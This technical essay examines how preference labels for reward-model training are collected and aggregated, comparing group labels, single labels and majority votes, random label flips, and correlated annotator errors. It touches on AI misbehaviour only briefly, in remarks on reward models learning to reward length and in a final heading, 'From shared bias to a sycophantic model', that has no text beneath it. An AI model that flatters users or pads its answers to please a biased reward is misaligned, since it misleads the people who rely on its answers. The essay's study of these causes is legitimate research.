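If GPT-4o's judgments were all correct, 80.5% agreement would correspond to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations, more than twice the gap in the worked example. A developer who labels by source can therefore get cleaner labels without using sets, by choosing two models with a larger gap between them.

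### When the label on a set is wrong

Under mDPO, every response in a set gets the same push, up if the set is preferred and down if it is not. With 20 responses in each set, one wrong label therefore pushes all 40 the wrong way, including those that an annotator would have ranked correctly one pair at a time.

When each set has 20 responses, a wrong label on a pair of sets pushes the model no harder in total than one wrong DPO comparison with the same score gap, because each response gets only a twentieth of the push. But grouping a fixed number of responses produces fewer labels, so mistakes average out less. Suppose annotators choose the wrong side 10% of the time. If they label 1,000 pairs one by one, they reverse about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of 9. If they label the same responses as 50 pairs of sets, with 20 responses in each set, they get about five labels wrong. This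 also reverses about 100 pairs, but with a standard deviation of 42.

Grouping over responses averages out mistakes about single responses, such as a misread sentence. It doesn't protect against mistakes in the label itself, and it lets a malicious annotator mislabel 40 responses with one click.

### More responses or cleaner labels?

Later work on group losses reports clear gains, but mostly for reasons unrelated to noisy labels. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these losses, including mDPO's, with ordinary DPO. Several models wrote responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. In the main setup, the eight highest-scoring responses formed the preferred set and the eight lowest-scoring formed the rejected set. Ordinary DPO used one random pair from the same sets.

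A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model averaged 48.5 across the benchmarks with DPO, 51.2 with mDPO's loss, and 52.0 with All-Pairs, which averages the DPO loss over every pairing of a preferred response with a rejected one. A 32-billion-parameter model, trained on smaller sets, improved from 56.5 with DPO to 57.5 with mDPO's loss and 59.6 with All-Pairs. But with a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, no group loss beat DPO on the overall average. The seven-billion-parameter model's scores improved as the total number of responses per prompt rose from two to eight, and changed little at 16.

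Leng and colleagues explain the gain from All-Pairs with an argument about variance. Each training step follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model reduces the loss fastest. With one random pair, the gradient depends on which pair comes up. Averaging over all the pairs gives the same gradient in expectation and removes the luck of the draw:

variance with a random pair = variance with All-Pairs + average squared distance between the two gradients

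The last term can't be negative, so All-Pairs never has the higher variance. But this argument doesn't account for errors in the labels. If the reward model scores padded answers too highly and puts them in the preferred set, both methods have the same error in their expected gradient. Lower variance then only makes training follow that error more consistently.

The experiments don't test robustness to wrong labels either. In a second setting, a rule checked the final answers to math problems, so the labels had little noise, and the group losses still scored between 46.6 and 47.6, compared with 45.7 for DPO. This seems to conflict with the finding that grouping gave no advantage with GPT-4o's labels. The difference may be that GPT-4o gave one label to each pair of sets, while the rule checked every response separately, so each preferred response had a better final answer than each rejected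 one. A computer can easily run sixteen separate checks per prompt, but paying people to do them would cost far more than paying for a single group label.

*DGPO* (2026) also uses a group method to improve accuracy. It trains models to distinguish solutions to a math problem from solutions to its reversed version, and raised average accuracy by up to 3.6%.

In *ADPO*, by contrast, Wang (2025) deliberately added noise in 12 small synthetic tests. Methods that trained on whole lists of candidates came first in 11 of them. But these methods gave each candidate its own target probability and changed the loss in other ways too, so the result is only indirect evidence for giving a whole set one label.

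### A test with human users

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues had people compare groups themselves. Ten users with experience in reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. Each spent 21 minutes giving feedback through each of two interfaces. One showed two clips of the robot at a time. The other arranged all the clips by similarity and let the user select two groups and say which was better.

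The software turned each group answer back into ordinary pairs. For groups of m and n clips, it drew as many pairs as there were clips in the larger group, so every clip appeared at least once. The researchers had also tried using all m × n pairs, but the robots then often got stuck in mediocre behavior.

Users produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time when they compared groups instead of single pairs. Measured against the robot's true reward, 10.8% of the preferences from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% of those from pairs. At these rates, users gave about 167 correct and 20 wrong preferences with groups in the time they took to give 87 correct and 13 wrong ones with pairs. Robots trained on the group feedback earned 61% more reward on average, but the sample was too small for Kompatscher and colleagues to claim statistical significance.

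This experiment comes closest to testing whether group comparisons reduce human error without taking more time, because users had the same amount of time with both interfaces. The drop in errors was small, and grouping may not have caused all of it, because users found about a third of the comparisons themselves and could look for contrasts that were easy to judge.

Simulations of six tasks help separate the causes. The simulated users saw each clip's true reward plus random noise, and they made slightly fewer mistakes when comparing groups, as expected from averaging. They also skipped groups whose rewards overlapped too much. But when the researchers gave every method the same number of preferences, plain group comparison did worse than single pairs, with an average normalized reward of about 0 compared with 0.58. Simulated users who chose an informative spread of comparisons reached 0.92,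 although their lead over single pairs was not statistically significant. The advantage of groups therefore seems to come much more from the number and choice of comparisons than from cleaner labels.

The noise in these simulations was random, so they don't show what happens when users share a bias. Real users also found the group interface more demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues warn that inattentive users can add more noise with it, because one careless answer produces several wrong preferences.

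## The case for labelling more comparisons once each

Suppose a developer has one label on a comparison and can afford one more. The second label could go on the same comparison, where it might expose a mistake, or on a new one. Advocates of single labelling would choose the new comparison, because training a reward model averages over annotators' mistakes anyway and the new comparison also covers a prompt that the model hasn't seen. Single labelling is already the usual practice. The MultiPref dataset has four labels per comparison, but *ResponseRank* (2025) used just one, picked at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

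### What random flips do to a fitted preference

Suppose careful annotators choose A over B with probability P, and accidents then reverse a random share ε of the labels. The share of labels for A becomes (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P). Subtracting one half gives

share for A − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(P − 1/2)

If accidents reverse fewer than half the labels, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the share for A stays on the same side of one half as P. The fitted preference therefore keeps its direction but becomes weaker. In the table, A's true lead is 2 points.

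| Labels flipped | Share for A | Fitted lead of A | Comparisons needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 73% | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.31 | 25 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.15 | 100 |

The last column is a rule of thumb. A single comparison usually reveals little about any one quality of a good answer, such as accuracy, because the two responses differ in many other ways too. Flips multiply this signal by 1 − 2ε but leave the unrelated variation about as large as before. Averaging n comparisons reduces that variation only by a factor of √n, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to see the signal as clearly as without flips. The number needed nearly triples as the flip rate rises from 0% to 20%, and quadruples from 40% to 45%.

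A reward model has to fit many pairs at once, and when labels are flipped, the win rates no longer follow the logistic Bradley–Terry curve. With 20% of labels reversed, even an overwhelmingly better response wins only 80% of the time, while the curve keeps rising towards 100%. A linear model with enough data still learns weights that point in the right direction, by a general result proved in *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022). The result requires annotators to favor the better response more often than not, however small its lead, which is true for random flips below 50%. It also requires the features that don't affect the true preference to vary independently of those that do.

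### What three votes are worth

If annotators have competence p and err independently, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. The signal in a single label is 2p − 1, which is zero for a guess and one for a perfect label. For the majority it is

2(3p² − 2p³) − 1 = (2p − 1)(1 + 2p(1 − p))

Three votes therefore multiply the signal by 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5. By the rule of thumb, a label's value grows with the square of its signal, so a majority label is worth at most 2.25 single labels on separate comparisons but takes three labels to produce.

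Preparing a comparison also costs money, since someone has to find a prompt and generate two responses. If preparation costs as much as c labels, a comparison costs as much as c + 3 labels with three votes and c + 1 with one. The last column of the table gives the value of c at which the two options are equally good.

| Competence p | Value of a majority of three, in single labels | Break-even preparation cost, in labels |
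|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

Voting compares best with single labelling when annotators are unreliable and comparisons are expensive to prepare. In the summarization project, three votes raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%. If the researchers' choice counts as correct, a majority label there was about as informative as 1.5 single labels. With the $15,000 budget from the earlier example, 30,000 single labels would be about twice as informative as 10,000 majority labels if the comparisons cost nothing to prepare.

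A similar calculation applies to testing. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that, with a large enough fixed budget of labels, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two classifiers. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, margin and budget numerically, and one label per item was consistently best.

Suppose one reward model is right on 85% of comparisons and another on 75%, the test annotators are right 75% of the time, and all errors are independent. Using 300 labels to test on 300 comparisons, with one label each, picks the better model about 94% of the time. Using them on 100 comparisons, with three votes each, picks it about 89% of the time. Single labels make the 10-point gap between the models look like about 5 points, but they order the models more reliably.

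Dorner and Hardt's theorem can fail if unlabeled items are expensive, if voting mainly corrects labels on items that favor the better classifier, or if labeling errors systematically favor the worse one. The last could easily happen with preference data, for instance if the worse reward model and the test annotators both favor long answers.

### Keeping every vote or only the majority

The theorem is about test sets, but Cheng and colleagues analyzed training, using a model that also applies to preferences. The model represents each comparison as a list of numbers x, which could be differences between two responses, such as in accuracy, tone and length. The true reward weights these numbers by θ, and each of m annotators independently chooses the first response with probability σ(θ·x). This is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward.

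The direction of the weights determines which response wins each pair, and their length determines how lopsided the votes are. Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of estimating θ from n comparisons with m labels each. One fits the logistic loss to every label separately, and the other fits it to the majority label alone. The table gives their results for normally distributed features as m grows.

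| | Fit to every label | Fit to majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model: variance of the direction | falls as 1/m | falls as 1/√m |
| Correct model: fitted strength | correct | too large by a factor that grows as √m |
| Wrong model: variance of the direction | stops falling | falls as 1/√m |
| Wrong model: fitted strength | off by a factor that doesn't grow | too large by a factor that grows as √m |

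The majority fit learns more slowly because a majority label is informative only when the vote could have gone either way. If A is so much better that a majority of nine annotators is almost certain to favor it, the outcome doesn't help estimate θ. As m grows, the vote stays uncertain only for pairs whose true lead is within about 1/√m of zero, and these make up about 1/√m of the data. The majority fit therefore uses the equivalent of about n√m of the nm votes that the developer paid for.

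The size of this loss depends on how hard the comparisons are. Majority labels are nearly as good as the full set of votes when most pairs are close to a coin toss, but they lose more when most pairs are easy. In the easiest cases, extra votes can even worsen a model fitted to majority labels, because the labels become so consistent that the model can separate them perfectly and the fit becomes unstable.

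Majority labels also make the reward model overconfident. If annotators prefer A 70% of the time, A's correct lead in reward is 0.85. A majority vote of nine annotators favours A 90% of the time, and a reward model trained on those votes learns a lead of 2.2. Reinforcement learning then behaves roughly as if the developer had cut the penalty for drifting to 40% of its intended value. The ranking of responses doesn't change, so a developer could compensate with a higher penalty if they knew the right factor. But Cheng and colleagues prove that the factor can't be determined from majority labels alone. A developer would also need to know the number of annotators and the shape of their response curve to tell a strong preference from a weak one exaggerated by voting.

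Graded labels, like repeated votes, can measure how strong a preference is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and learned from the data how large a score gap each grade represents. The models predicted new grades to within one level about 85% of the time. Asking one annotator for a grade is cheaper than asking three for a vote, but annotators may use the grades differently.

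### When majority labels are the safer choice

Cheng and colleagues' results for wrong models provide the best argument for aggregation. Suppose the annotators' response curve isn't logistic, and the fitted model predicts that 80% of annotators will prefer one response in a pair when only 70% do. More votes on that pair measure the 70% more precisely, but the model still can't match it. The mismatch shifts the weights in a direction that depends on which pairs the dataset contains, and only new pairs average out that shift. A majority label depends much less on the curve. As long as annotators prefer the better response more often than not, more votes make the majority label more likely to be right.

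Preference models are probably always somewhat wrong. Random clicking by some annotators is enough to flatten the preference curve. A developer who already has ten votes on each comparison and doesn't trust the Bradley–Terry formula therefore has a good reason to train on the majority vote.

This is weaker support for buying the ten votes in the first place. The table holds the number of comparisons fixed, so each extra vote costs extra money. With a fixed budget of B labels, the number of comparisons is B/m, and the rates change:

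- correct model, every label: variance proportional to 1/B, whatever m is
- either model, majority labels: variance proportional to √m/B
- wrong model, every label: variance that grows with m, roughly in proportion to m/B when m is large

None of these rates improves as m, the number of labels per comparison, rises. If the model is correct, repeated votes do no harm as long as the developer keeps them all, but reducing them to a majority loses accuracy. If the model is wrong, one label per comparison still looks best, and majority voting limits the damage when the developer has already bought more labels. These rates apply to large samples and don't include the cost of preparing comparisons.

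They also assume that fitting the wrong curve leaves the direction of the weights intact. If the features that matter are entangled with those that don't, a fit to separate labels can give the wrong direction, and new comparisons won't correct it. Dorner and Hardt cite later work by Cheng and Duchi showing that taking the majority of repeated votes can lead to the right answer in some cases where learning directly from separate labels cannot.

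A third option is to keep every vote and correct the model. Cheng and colleagues show that this recovers the fast 1/m rate if the developer can accurately estimate each annotator's response curve, including how sharply the annotator distinguishes better from worse. The Dawid–Skene method and related methods produce such estimates.

Tests on images mostly agreed with the theory. One dataset had 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each photograph with 39 labels. Models trained on every label made fewer errors than models trained on the majority label, and their confidence better matched how much the annotators disagreed. On 10,000 everyday images with about 50 labels each, the two methods did about equally well, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of annotators agreed, training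 on every label again did better. They varied the number of labels per image but kept the images fixed, so these tests compare ways of using repeated labels and don't show whether the repeated labels were worth collecting.

### Experiments at a fixed budget

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested that directly by spending a budget of 12,000 labels either on 12,000 items with one label each or on 4,000 items with three labels each, combined by majority vote. They used four language tasks and three models, ranging from a simple bag-of-words classifier to a network with 750 million parameters. Majority voting scored lower on every task with every model. The average score for detecting offensive language was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority labels. For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the averages were 58.7 and 56.9.

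The researchers also trained on 12,000 items with reference labels, which would have cost several times the budget, and scored 82.0 and 59.6 on the two tasks. Cleaning all 12,000 labels would therefore have raised each score by less than one point. Giving up two-thirds of the items lowered the scores by more than the better labels raised them.

Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise. They labeled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 items where the model's predictions differed most from the annotator's labels. The scores were 81.6 and 59.1, slightly better than with single labels throughout. If a developer buys repeated votes, they seem most useful on suspicious labels.

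When each comparison is labelled only once, a developer can't check annotators against one another, but can check them against a model trained on all their raw labels. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) do this in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*. They estimate each annotator's reliability from their disagreements with the model's predictions, then train again with each label weighted by that estimate. Two rounds were enough for substantial gains. The method needs many labels from each annotator and a model that learns the general pattern without memorizing the mistakes.

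Khetan and colleagues also derived a limit on the error of the resulting model. For a fixed and sufficiently large number of labels, the limit is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β)

where r is the number of labels per example and β is the average probability that Bayes' rule still assigns to the wrong answer after r labels. More votes reduce β but raise √r. At a competence of 0.9, the expression is 1.56 for one label and 1.93 for three, so single labels are better. At 0.7 it is 6.25 for one and 4.67 for three, and voting is better. The threshold above which labeling once is optimal is about 0.825.

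If their errors were independent, InstructGPT's contractors would have a competence of about 0.84, just above the threshold by this measure. The labelers in the summarization project, who matched the researchers 72% of the time, would be below it. But the formula only gives an upper bound on the error, so the true threshold may be lower.

Khetan and colleagues' experiments suggest that, with a fixed number of labels, it is better to label more examples once each than fewer examples several times. In one test, 20% of simulated workers labelled images perfectly and the rest guessed among ten categories, so only 28% of labels were right on average. The team's method still had its lowest error when each label went to a different image. Single labels also worked best on a larger image collection with 1.2 million simulated labels, and on 35,000 real crowd labels.

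However, the result depends on the training method. In the simulation with 20% perfect workers, a conventional version of Dawid–Skene improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, because it cannot estimate the accuracy of workers who never label the same images. Dorner and Hardt mention an older study in which decision trees also did better with repeated labels when the labels were very noisy. With large neural networks and ordinary noise, the evidence favors single labels, though none of these tests used preference comparisons.

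The best choice can also depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents, and trained language models on five yes-or-no tasks. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels. Between $256 and $1,024 a mixture was best, and above that only good labels. The experiment shows that buying many weak labels can stop being the best choice once a developer can afford enough good ones, although a good label is not the same as a majority of ten weak ones.

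Results from preference data also suggest that adding more comparisons doesn't always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports almost no improvement from adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the initial set. After curation, 290,000 comparisons were enough for a reward model with eight billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Independent mistakes should have averaged out over 12 million comparisons, so either the new comparisons taught the model little or their errors were systematic. Humans and AI selected and corrected the curated comparisons together, so the result isn't a test of majority voting, but it does count against buying new comparisons indiscriminately.

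### Flipping preference labels on purpose

Several researchers have deliberately flipped labels to measure how much random noise preference training can tolerate. In two studies from 2024, performance fell modestly at first, then steeply as the share of flipped labels approached half.

Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped, but their reward models, with 350 million to seven billion parameters, already lost some accuracy at 30%. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels, the models kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy. On HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments from Anthropic, the chat version of Llama 2 kept 93%, but the base version kept only 79%. That is a large loss, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the base version's best accuracy were 70%, for example, it would have dropped to about 55%.

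The rule of thumb roughly predicts these losses. Flipping 30% of labels should be like dividing the data by 6.3, or halving it 2.6 times. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, doubling the data improved accuracy by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. The flips should therefore reduce accuracy by 6% to 12%, and the actual losses were 6% to 15%.

Flipping labels also made some models better calibrated. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the average gap between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Its confidence had been too high, and the noise moved its predictions towards 50%, whereas majority voting raises confidence.

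Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, examined the trained language model. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. A much larger reward model supplied the correct labels, so they knew exactly how many training labels were wrong. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's.

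Each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random. Making errors more common on close pairs gave about the same results as flipping labels at a uniform rate across all pairs. Neither a stronger drift penalty nor more dropout, a standard defense against overfitting, reduced the harm, but discarding comparisons with low-confidence labels helped with some types of noise.

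Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, provided a theory of this pattern for DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC. They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each correct answer, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are well separated, the error on new examples stays close to zero as long as the flip rate ε satisfies

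ε ≤ 1/2 − C √(log N / N)

where N is the number of comparisons and C is smaller when the clusters are tighter. The tolerable flip rate approaches one half as the data grow. Moving it from 40% to 45% halves the distance to one half, which takes slightly more than four times as many comparisons, close to the fourfold increase in the first table. With overlapping clusters, the required number of comparisons rises much faster. Im and Li trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's collections of statements about attitudes and behavior, and accuracy fell at different speeds depending on how separable the examples were.

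*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows most clearly how single labels can average out noise. In its setup, every pair of responses in a set is compared and labelled once, and a response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With 300,000 comparisons, the set can contain 774 responses, each compared with 773 others, so noise moves a response's score by less than two percentage points on average. The paper proves that picking the highest-scoring response comes ever closer to picking the truly best one as the set grows.

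Their main result is that the improvement a language model can gain by training against a reward model grows at most as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, however far the language model may drift. The same law holds for perfect labels and for any fixed level of Bradley–Terry noise. The researchers then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The formula fitted well with and without noise.

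This supports single labeling, but it also makes the choice less important. The improvement grows with the square root of log M, which is so slow that going from 10,000 to 30,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 6%. Cleaner labels wouldn't change that growth rate, though they can help when there are few comparisons.

### Errors that a coin toss leaves out

In all these flip experiments, each error occurs independently and at random. Some versions make errors more likely on close pairs, but which response benefits is still random. The errors therefore contain no pattern a model could learn, and averaging works as well as it can.

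Suppose instead that the longer response is better in 800 of 1,000 comparisons and that annotators always choose the longer one, so 20% of their labels are wrong. If the same number of errors fell at random, a reward model with enough data could still learn the right order for every pair. With these labels, it learns to reward length and gets the other 200 comparisons wrong. An experiment that flips 20% of labels at random would not reveal this problem. Someone who chooses which labels to flip can also keep the errors from cancelling out the way random ones do.

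Even if annotators share no bias, real errors are less independent than random flips, because each annotator labels many comparisons. InstructGPT's data came from about 40 contractors. If each contractor has individual leanings, for example towards a formal tone, the dataset contains about 40 independent leanings. Labelling another 10,000 comparisons with the same 40 people averages out their careless mistakes but doesn't change their average leaning. To reduce that average leaning, the developer has to hire more people, and can then give each comparison to just one of them.

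## The case that grouping entrenches shared error

Adding annotators dilutes a shared bias only if the new annotators have different biases. If most of the people a developer could hire prefer longer answers, or fall for the same confidently stated mistake, each extra vote tends to repeat the error instead of correcting it. Critics of grouping argue that a majority vote then does harm by hiding the judgments of the annotators who resisted the error.

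### The effective number of votes

Count a correct vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. One annotator's vote then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). If the errors of any two annotators have correlation ρ, their votes have covariance ρp(1 − p). The average of n votes has a variance equal to the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the average = p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

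For independent votes this is p(1 − p)/n. The average of n correlated votes therefore varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is the effective number of votes. When ρ is positive, this number approaches 1/ρ as n grows and never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, nine votes are worth five, and no crowd is worth more than ten. At 0.4, nine votes are worth 2.1, and the ceiling is 2.5.

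Survey statisticians use a correction called the Kish design effect for people sampled in clusters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply it to annotators who work for the same vendor under the same conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent annotators. At 0.2, they are equivalent to about 25. These correlations are illustrative, but they show that a large workforce may provide little independent information when its members make the same mistakes.

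The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but how often the majority is right also depends on where the correlation comes from.

### Comparisons that are hard for everyone

Annotators' errors can be correlated simply because some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose each comparison has its own competence c, the chance that any given annotator labels it correctly, and that annotators err independently once c is fixed. Across the whole dataset, one wrong vote suggests a hard comparison, so it makes the next vote more likely to be wrong too. The covariance between two votes equals the variance of c, so

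ρ = variance of c / (p(1 − p))

where p is the average of c.

Suppose c follows a Beta(1, 0.5) distribution, which has density 0.5/√(1 − c) between 0 and 1. Most comparisons are then fairly easy, with a long tail of hard ones. The average competence is 0.667 and the variance of c is 0.089, so ρ is 0.4. An infinitely large jury is right on exactly those comparisons where c is above one half. The chance that c exceeds x is √(1 − x), so the jury is right on √0.5, or 70.7%, of comparisons.

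| Annotators | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, ρ = 0.4 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 74.1% | 68.6% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 85.5% | 69.8% | 2.1 |
| 25 | 95.8% | 70.4% | 2.4 |
| No limit | 100% | 70.7% | 2.5 |

Going from one annotator to infinitely many adds only four percentage points, and three independent annotators do better than the whole infinite crowd.

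A simpler case shows what happens to the errors that remain. Suppose annotators have a competence of 0.8 on 80% of comparisons and only 0.3 on the other 20%, which are misleading, perhaps because the worse response is better written.

| | Single label | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons labeled wrongly | 20% | 2% |
| Misleading comparisons labeled wrongly | 70% | 90% |
| All comparisons labeled wrongly | 30% | 20% |
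| Share of wrong labels that fall on misleading comparisons | 47% | 92% |

Voting raises overall accuracy from 70% to 80%, but it also concentrates the remaining errors. With single labels, more than half the errors are scattered over ordinary comparisons, where they mostly cancel out in training. After the vote, nearly all the errors fall on the misleading comparisons. If those comparisons share a feature that a reward model can detect, such as a polished but mistaken answer, the model can learn the errors as a consistent pattern.

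### How much correlation a majority can survive

Several later theorems establish how much dependence between voters is compatible with Condorcet's conclusions. For large groups, a central quantity is the average covariance between voters. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) credits Krishna Ladha with showing in 1992 that the conclusions still hold if the average correlation stays below a bound. This bound is lower for larger juries.

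*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this to a broad family of voting rules, including votes among many options and averages of numerical estimates. A large group almost certainly finds the right answer if two main conditions hold. Each voter's expected vote must point to the right answer, and the average covariance between voters' errors must tend to zero as the group grows. Individual voters' errors can still be strongly correlated. For example, if each voter's errors correlate only with those of their acquaintances, the second condition holds as long as the average number of acquaintances grows more slowly than the group.

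This suggests recruiting annotators from many vendors. If annotators at the same vendor make similar mistakes but those at different vendors don't, then as a developer adds vendors of the same size, the share of annotator pairs from the same vendor falls towards zero, and so does the average covariance. Adding vendors doesn't make a misconception less common if it is widespread in the whole population. On a comparison that triggers it, most annotators' expected votes favor the wrong answer, so the other condition fails as well.

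Ladha also studied groups in which every set of voters of a given size behaves statistically like any other. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, this is equivalent to independent voting with a shared, randomly drawn competence. The Beta example has this structure. Pivato reports that, in the family it belongs to, the majority is more reliable than one voter but doesn't become certain to be right.

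The majority can also become certain to be right as a crowd grows, even if votes stay correlated. Suppose competence is 0.6 on half the comparisons and 0.9 on the other half. The correlation is 0.12, so no crowd has an effective size above 8.3, yet the majority of a large enough crowd is almost always right because competence is above one half on every comparison. In *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Peleg and Zamir (2008) construct a large family of cases in which the average covariance stays positive and the majority still becomes certain to be right.

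They also prove necessary conditions for a majority vote to approach certainty as the group grows. One is that average competence must exceed one half by at least the variance that remains in the vote share. If each annotator is right with probability p and every pair has the same correlation ρ, that variance is ρp(1 − p). When annotators are right 55% of the time, the majority can't approach certainty if the correlation is above about 0.20, however many of them vote, and a lower correlation doesn't guarantee that it will.

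The accuracy of a majority vote is harder to predict in small groups. For three voters who are each right 75% of the time, Kaniovski calculates that with a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the majority could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. Independent voters would reach 84%. The range is wide because the correlation determines how often any two voters are both right, but not how often all three are wrong at once.

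| | Least accurate majority | Most accurate majority |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 55% | 45% |
| Exactly two right | 15% | 45% |
| Exactly one right | 30% | 0% |
| None right | 0% | 10% |
| Majority right | 70% | 90% |

In the least accurate case, two voters are often wrong together, which gives the wrong answer just enough votes to win. In the most accurate case, voters are wrong either alone, and the others outvote them, or all together, when the third wrong vote makes no difference. A developer who measures only pairwise correlations can't tell these cases apart.

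Kaniovski also shows that enlarging a correlated jury can make it less accurate at first. In one of his models, votes depend on one another only through pairwise correlations. With a competence of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.4, a majority of three voters is right 59% of the time in this model, compared with 60% for a single voter. In another model with the same values, the correlation doesn't change how often the majority is right. Negative correlation usually helps, because voters who err on different comparisons can correct one another.

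### Why a very large jury can still be wrong

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that no realistic jury becomes infallible, however large, because it is hard to justify assuming that voters are both independent and competent. Independence is plausible only if one holds fixed everything that influences several voters at once. For annotators, this includes the wording of the two responses, the guidelines and any beliefs they share. But some combinations of these influences are misleading, and annotators are usually wrong when they occur. If one averages over the influences instead, annotators may be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated.

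Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace the assumption that voters are always better than chance with the weaker assumption that competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Accuracy then rises with group size, but only up to the probability that the shared influences favor the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. The Beta example meets this condition, and its limit of 70.7% is the share of comparisons that are not misleading.

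The example in which a fifth of the comparisons are misleading doesn't meet this condition, because competence is 0.2 below one half on that fifth and never exactly 0.2 above one half on the rest. As a result, accuracy peaks at 80.7% with 13 annotators, then slowly falls back towards 80% as more are added and the remaining correct labels on misleading comparisons disappear.

Even annotators who interpret the evidence perfectly may be wrong, because the evidence can be inconclusive. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a possible exception, in which each member of a group generates new, independent evidence, as when doctors run separate tests on one patient. Even then, something about the patient might make every test unreliable. By the same reasoning, annotators who each check a claim against a different source should be less prone to shared error than annotators who all read the same two responses,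 since extra readings of the same responses add interpretations but not necessarily evidence.

### What voting adds to a shared bias

Single labels would pass on much of the same error. In the example with misleading comparisons, 70% of the single labels on those comparisons favor the worse response. A reward model that can recognize such comparisons, and has enough data, will score the worse response higher with either kind of label, by 0.85 points with single labels and by 2.2 with nine-vote labels. But nine-vote labels also increase the correct leads on ordinary comparisons, from 1.4 to 3.9 points, so the mistaken preference becomes slightly weaker relative to them.

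If preparing a comparison costs nothing, spending the same budget on single labels instead of votes gives the reward model more evidence for the wrong rule, as well as more evidence for the right ones. On the misleading comparisons, a vote of nine doubles the signal in the wrong direction, from 0.4 to 0.8. By the earlier rule of thumb, one majority label is therefore worth four single labels as evidence for the mistake, but it takes nine labels to produce.

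The critics have a stronger argument about dissent. On a misleading comparison, an average of 2.7 of the nine annotators choose the better response, and all nine choose the worse one only 4% of the time. The separate votes would therefore almost always show that the comparison is disputed, and the majority label discards that information. But single labeling wouldn't reveal the dispute either, and a developer who groups can preserve the information by keeping the separate votes, which are already paid for.

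Voting also changes the relative strength of preferences. A vote of nine multiplies a response's fitted lead by 2.5 if 60% of annotators prefer it, and by 3.5 if 95% do. A bias that nearly all annotators share therefore grows stronger relative to preferences that only a slim majority holds. Raising the drift penalty can't correct this imbalance.

Methods that estimate reliability from agreement can add a further error. Suppose five annotators are each right 70% of the time, and the errors of two of them have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they had the same trainer. Those two agree on 79% of comparisons, while every other pair agrees on 58%. The spectral method assumes independent errors, so it treats the extra agreement as a sign of competence and gives each of the two nearly three times the weight of each of the others. When the two agree, they outvote the other three combined. The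 weighted vote is right 76% of the time, compared with 81% for a simple majority.

Here grouping gives the two annotators more influence than single labels would. With one label per comparison and equal workloads, they would supply 40% of the labels. Under the weighted vote, they decide 79% of the labels by themselves. The weighted vote is still more accurate than one annotator, so this is an argument against trusting the weights, not against collecting several votes.

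### From shared bias to a sycophantic model

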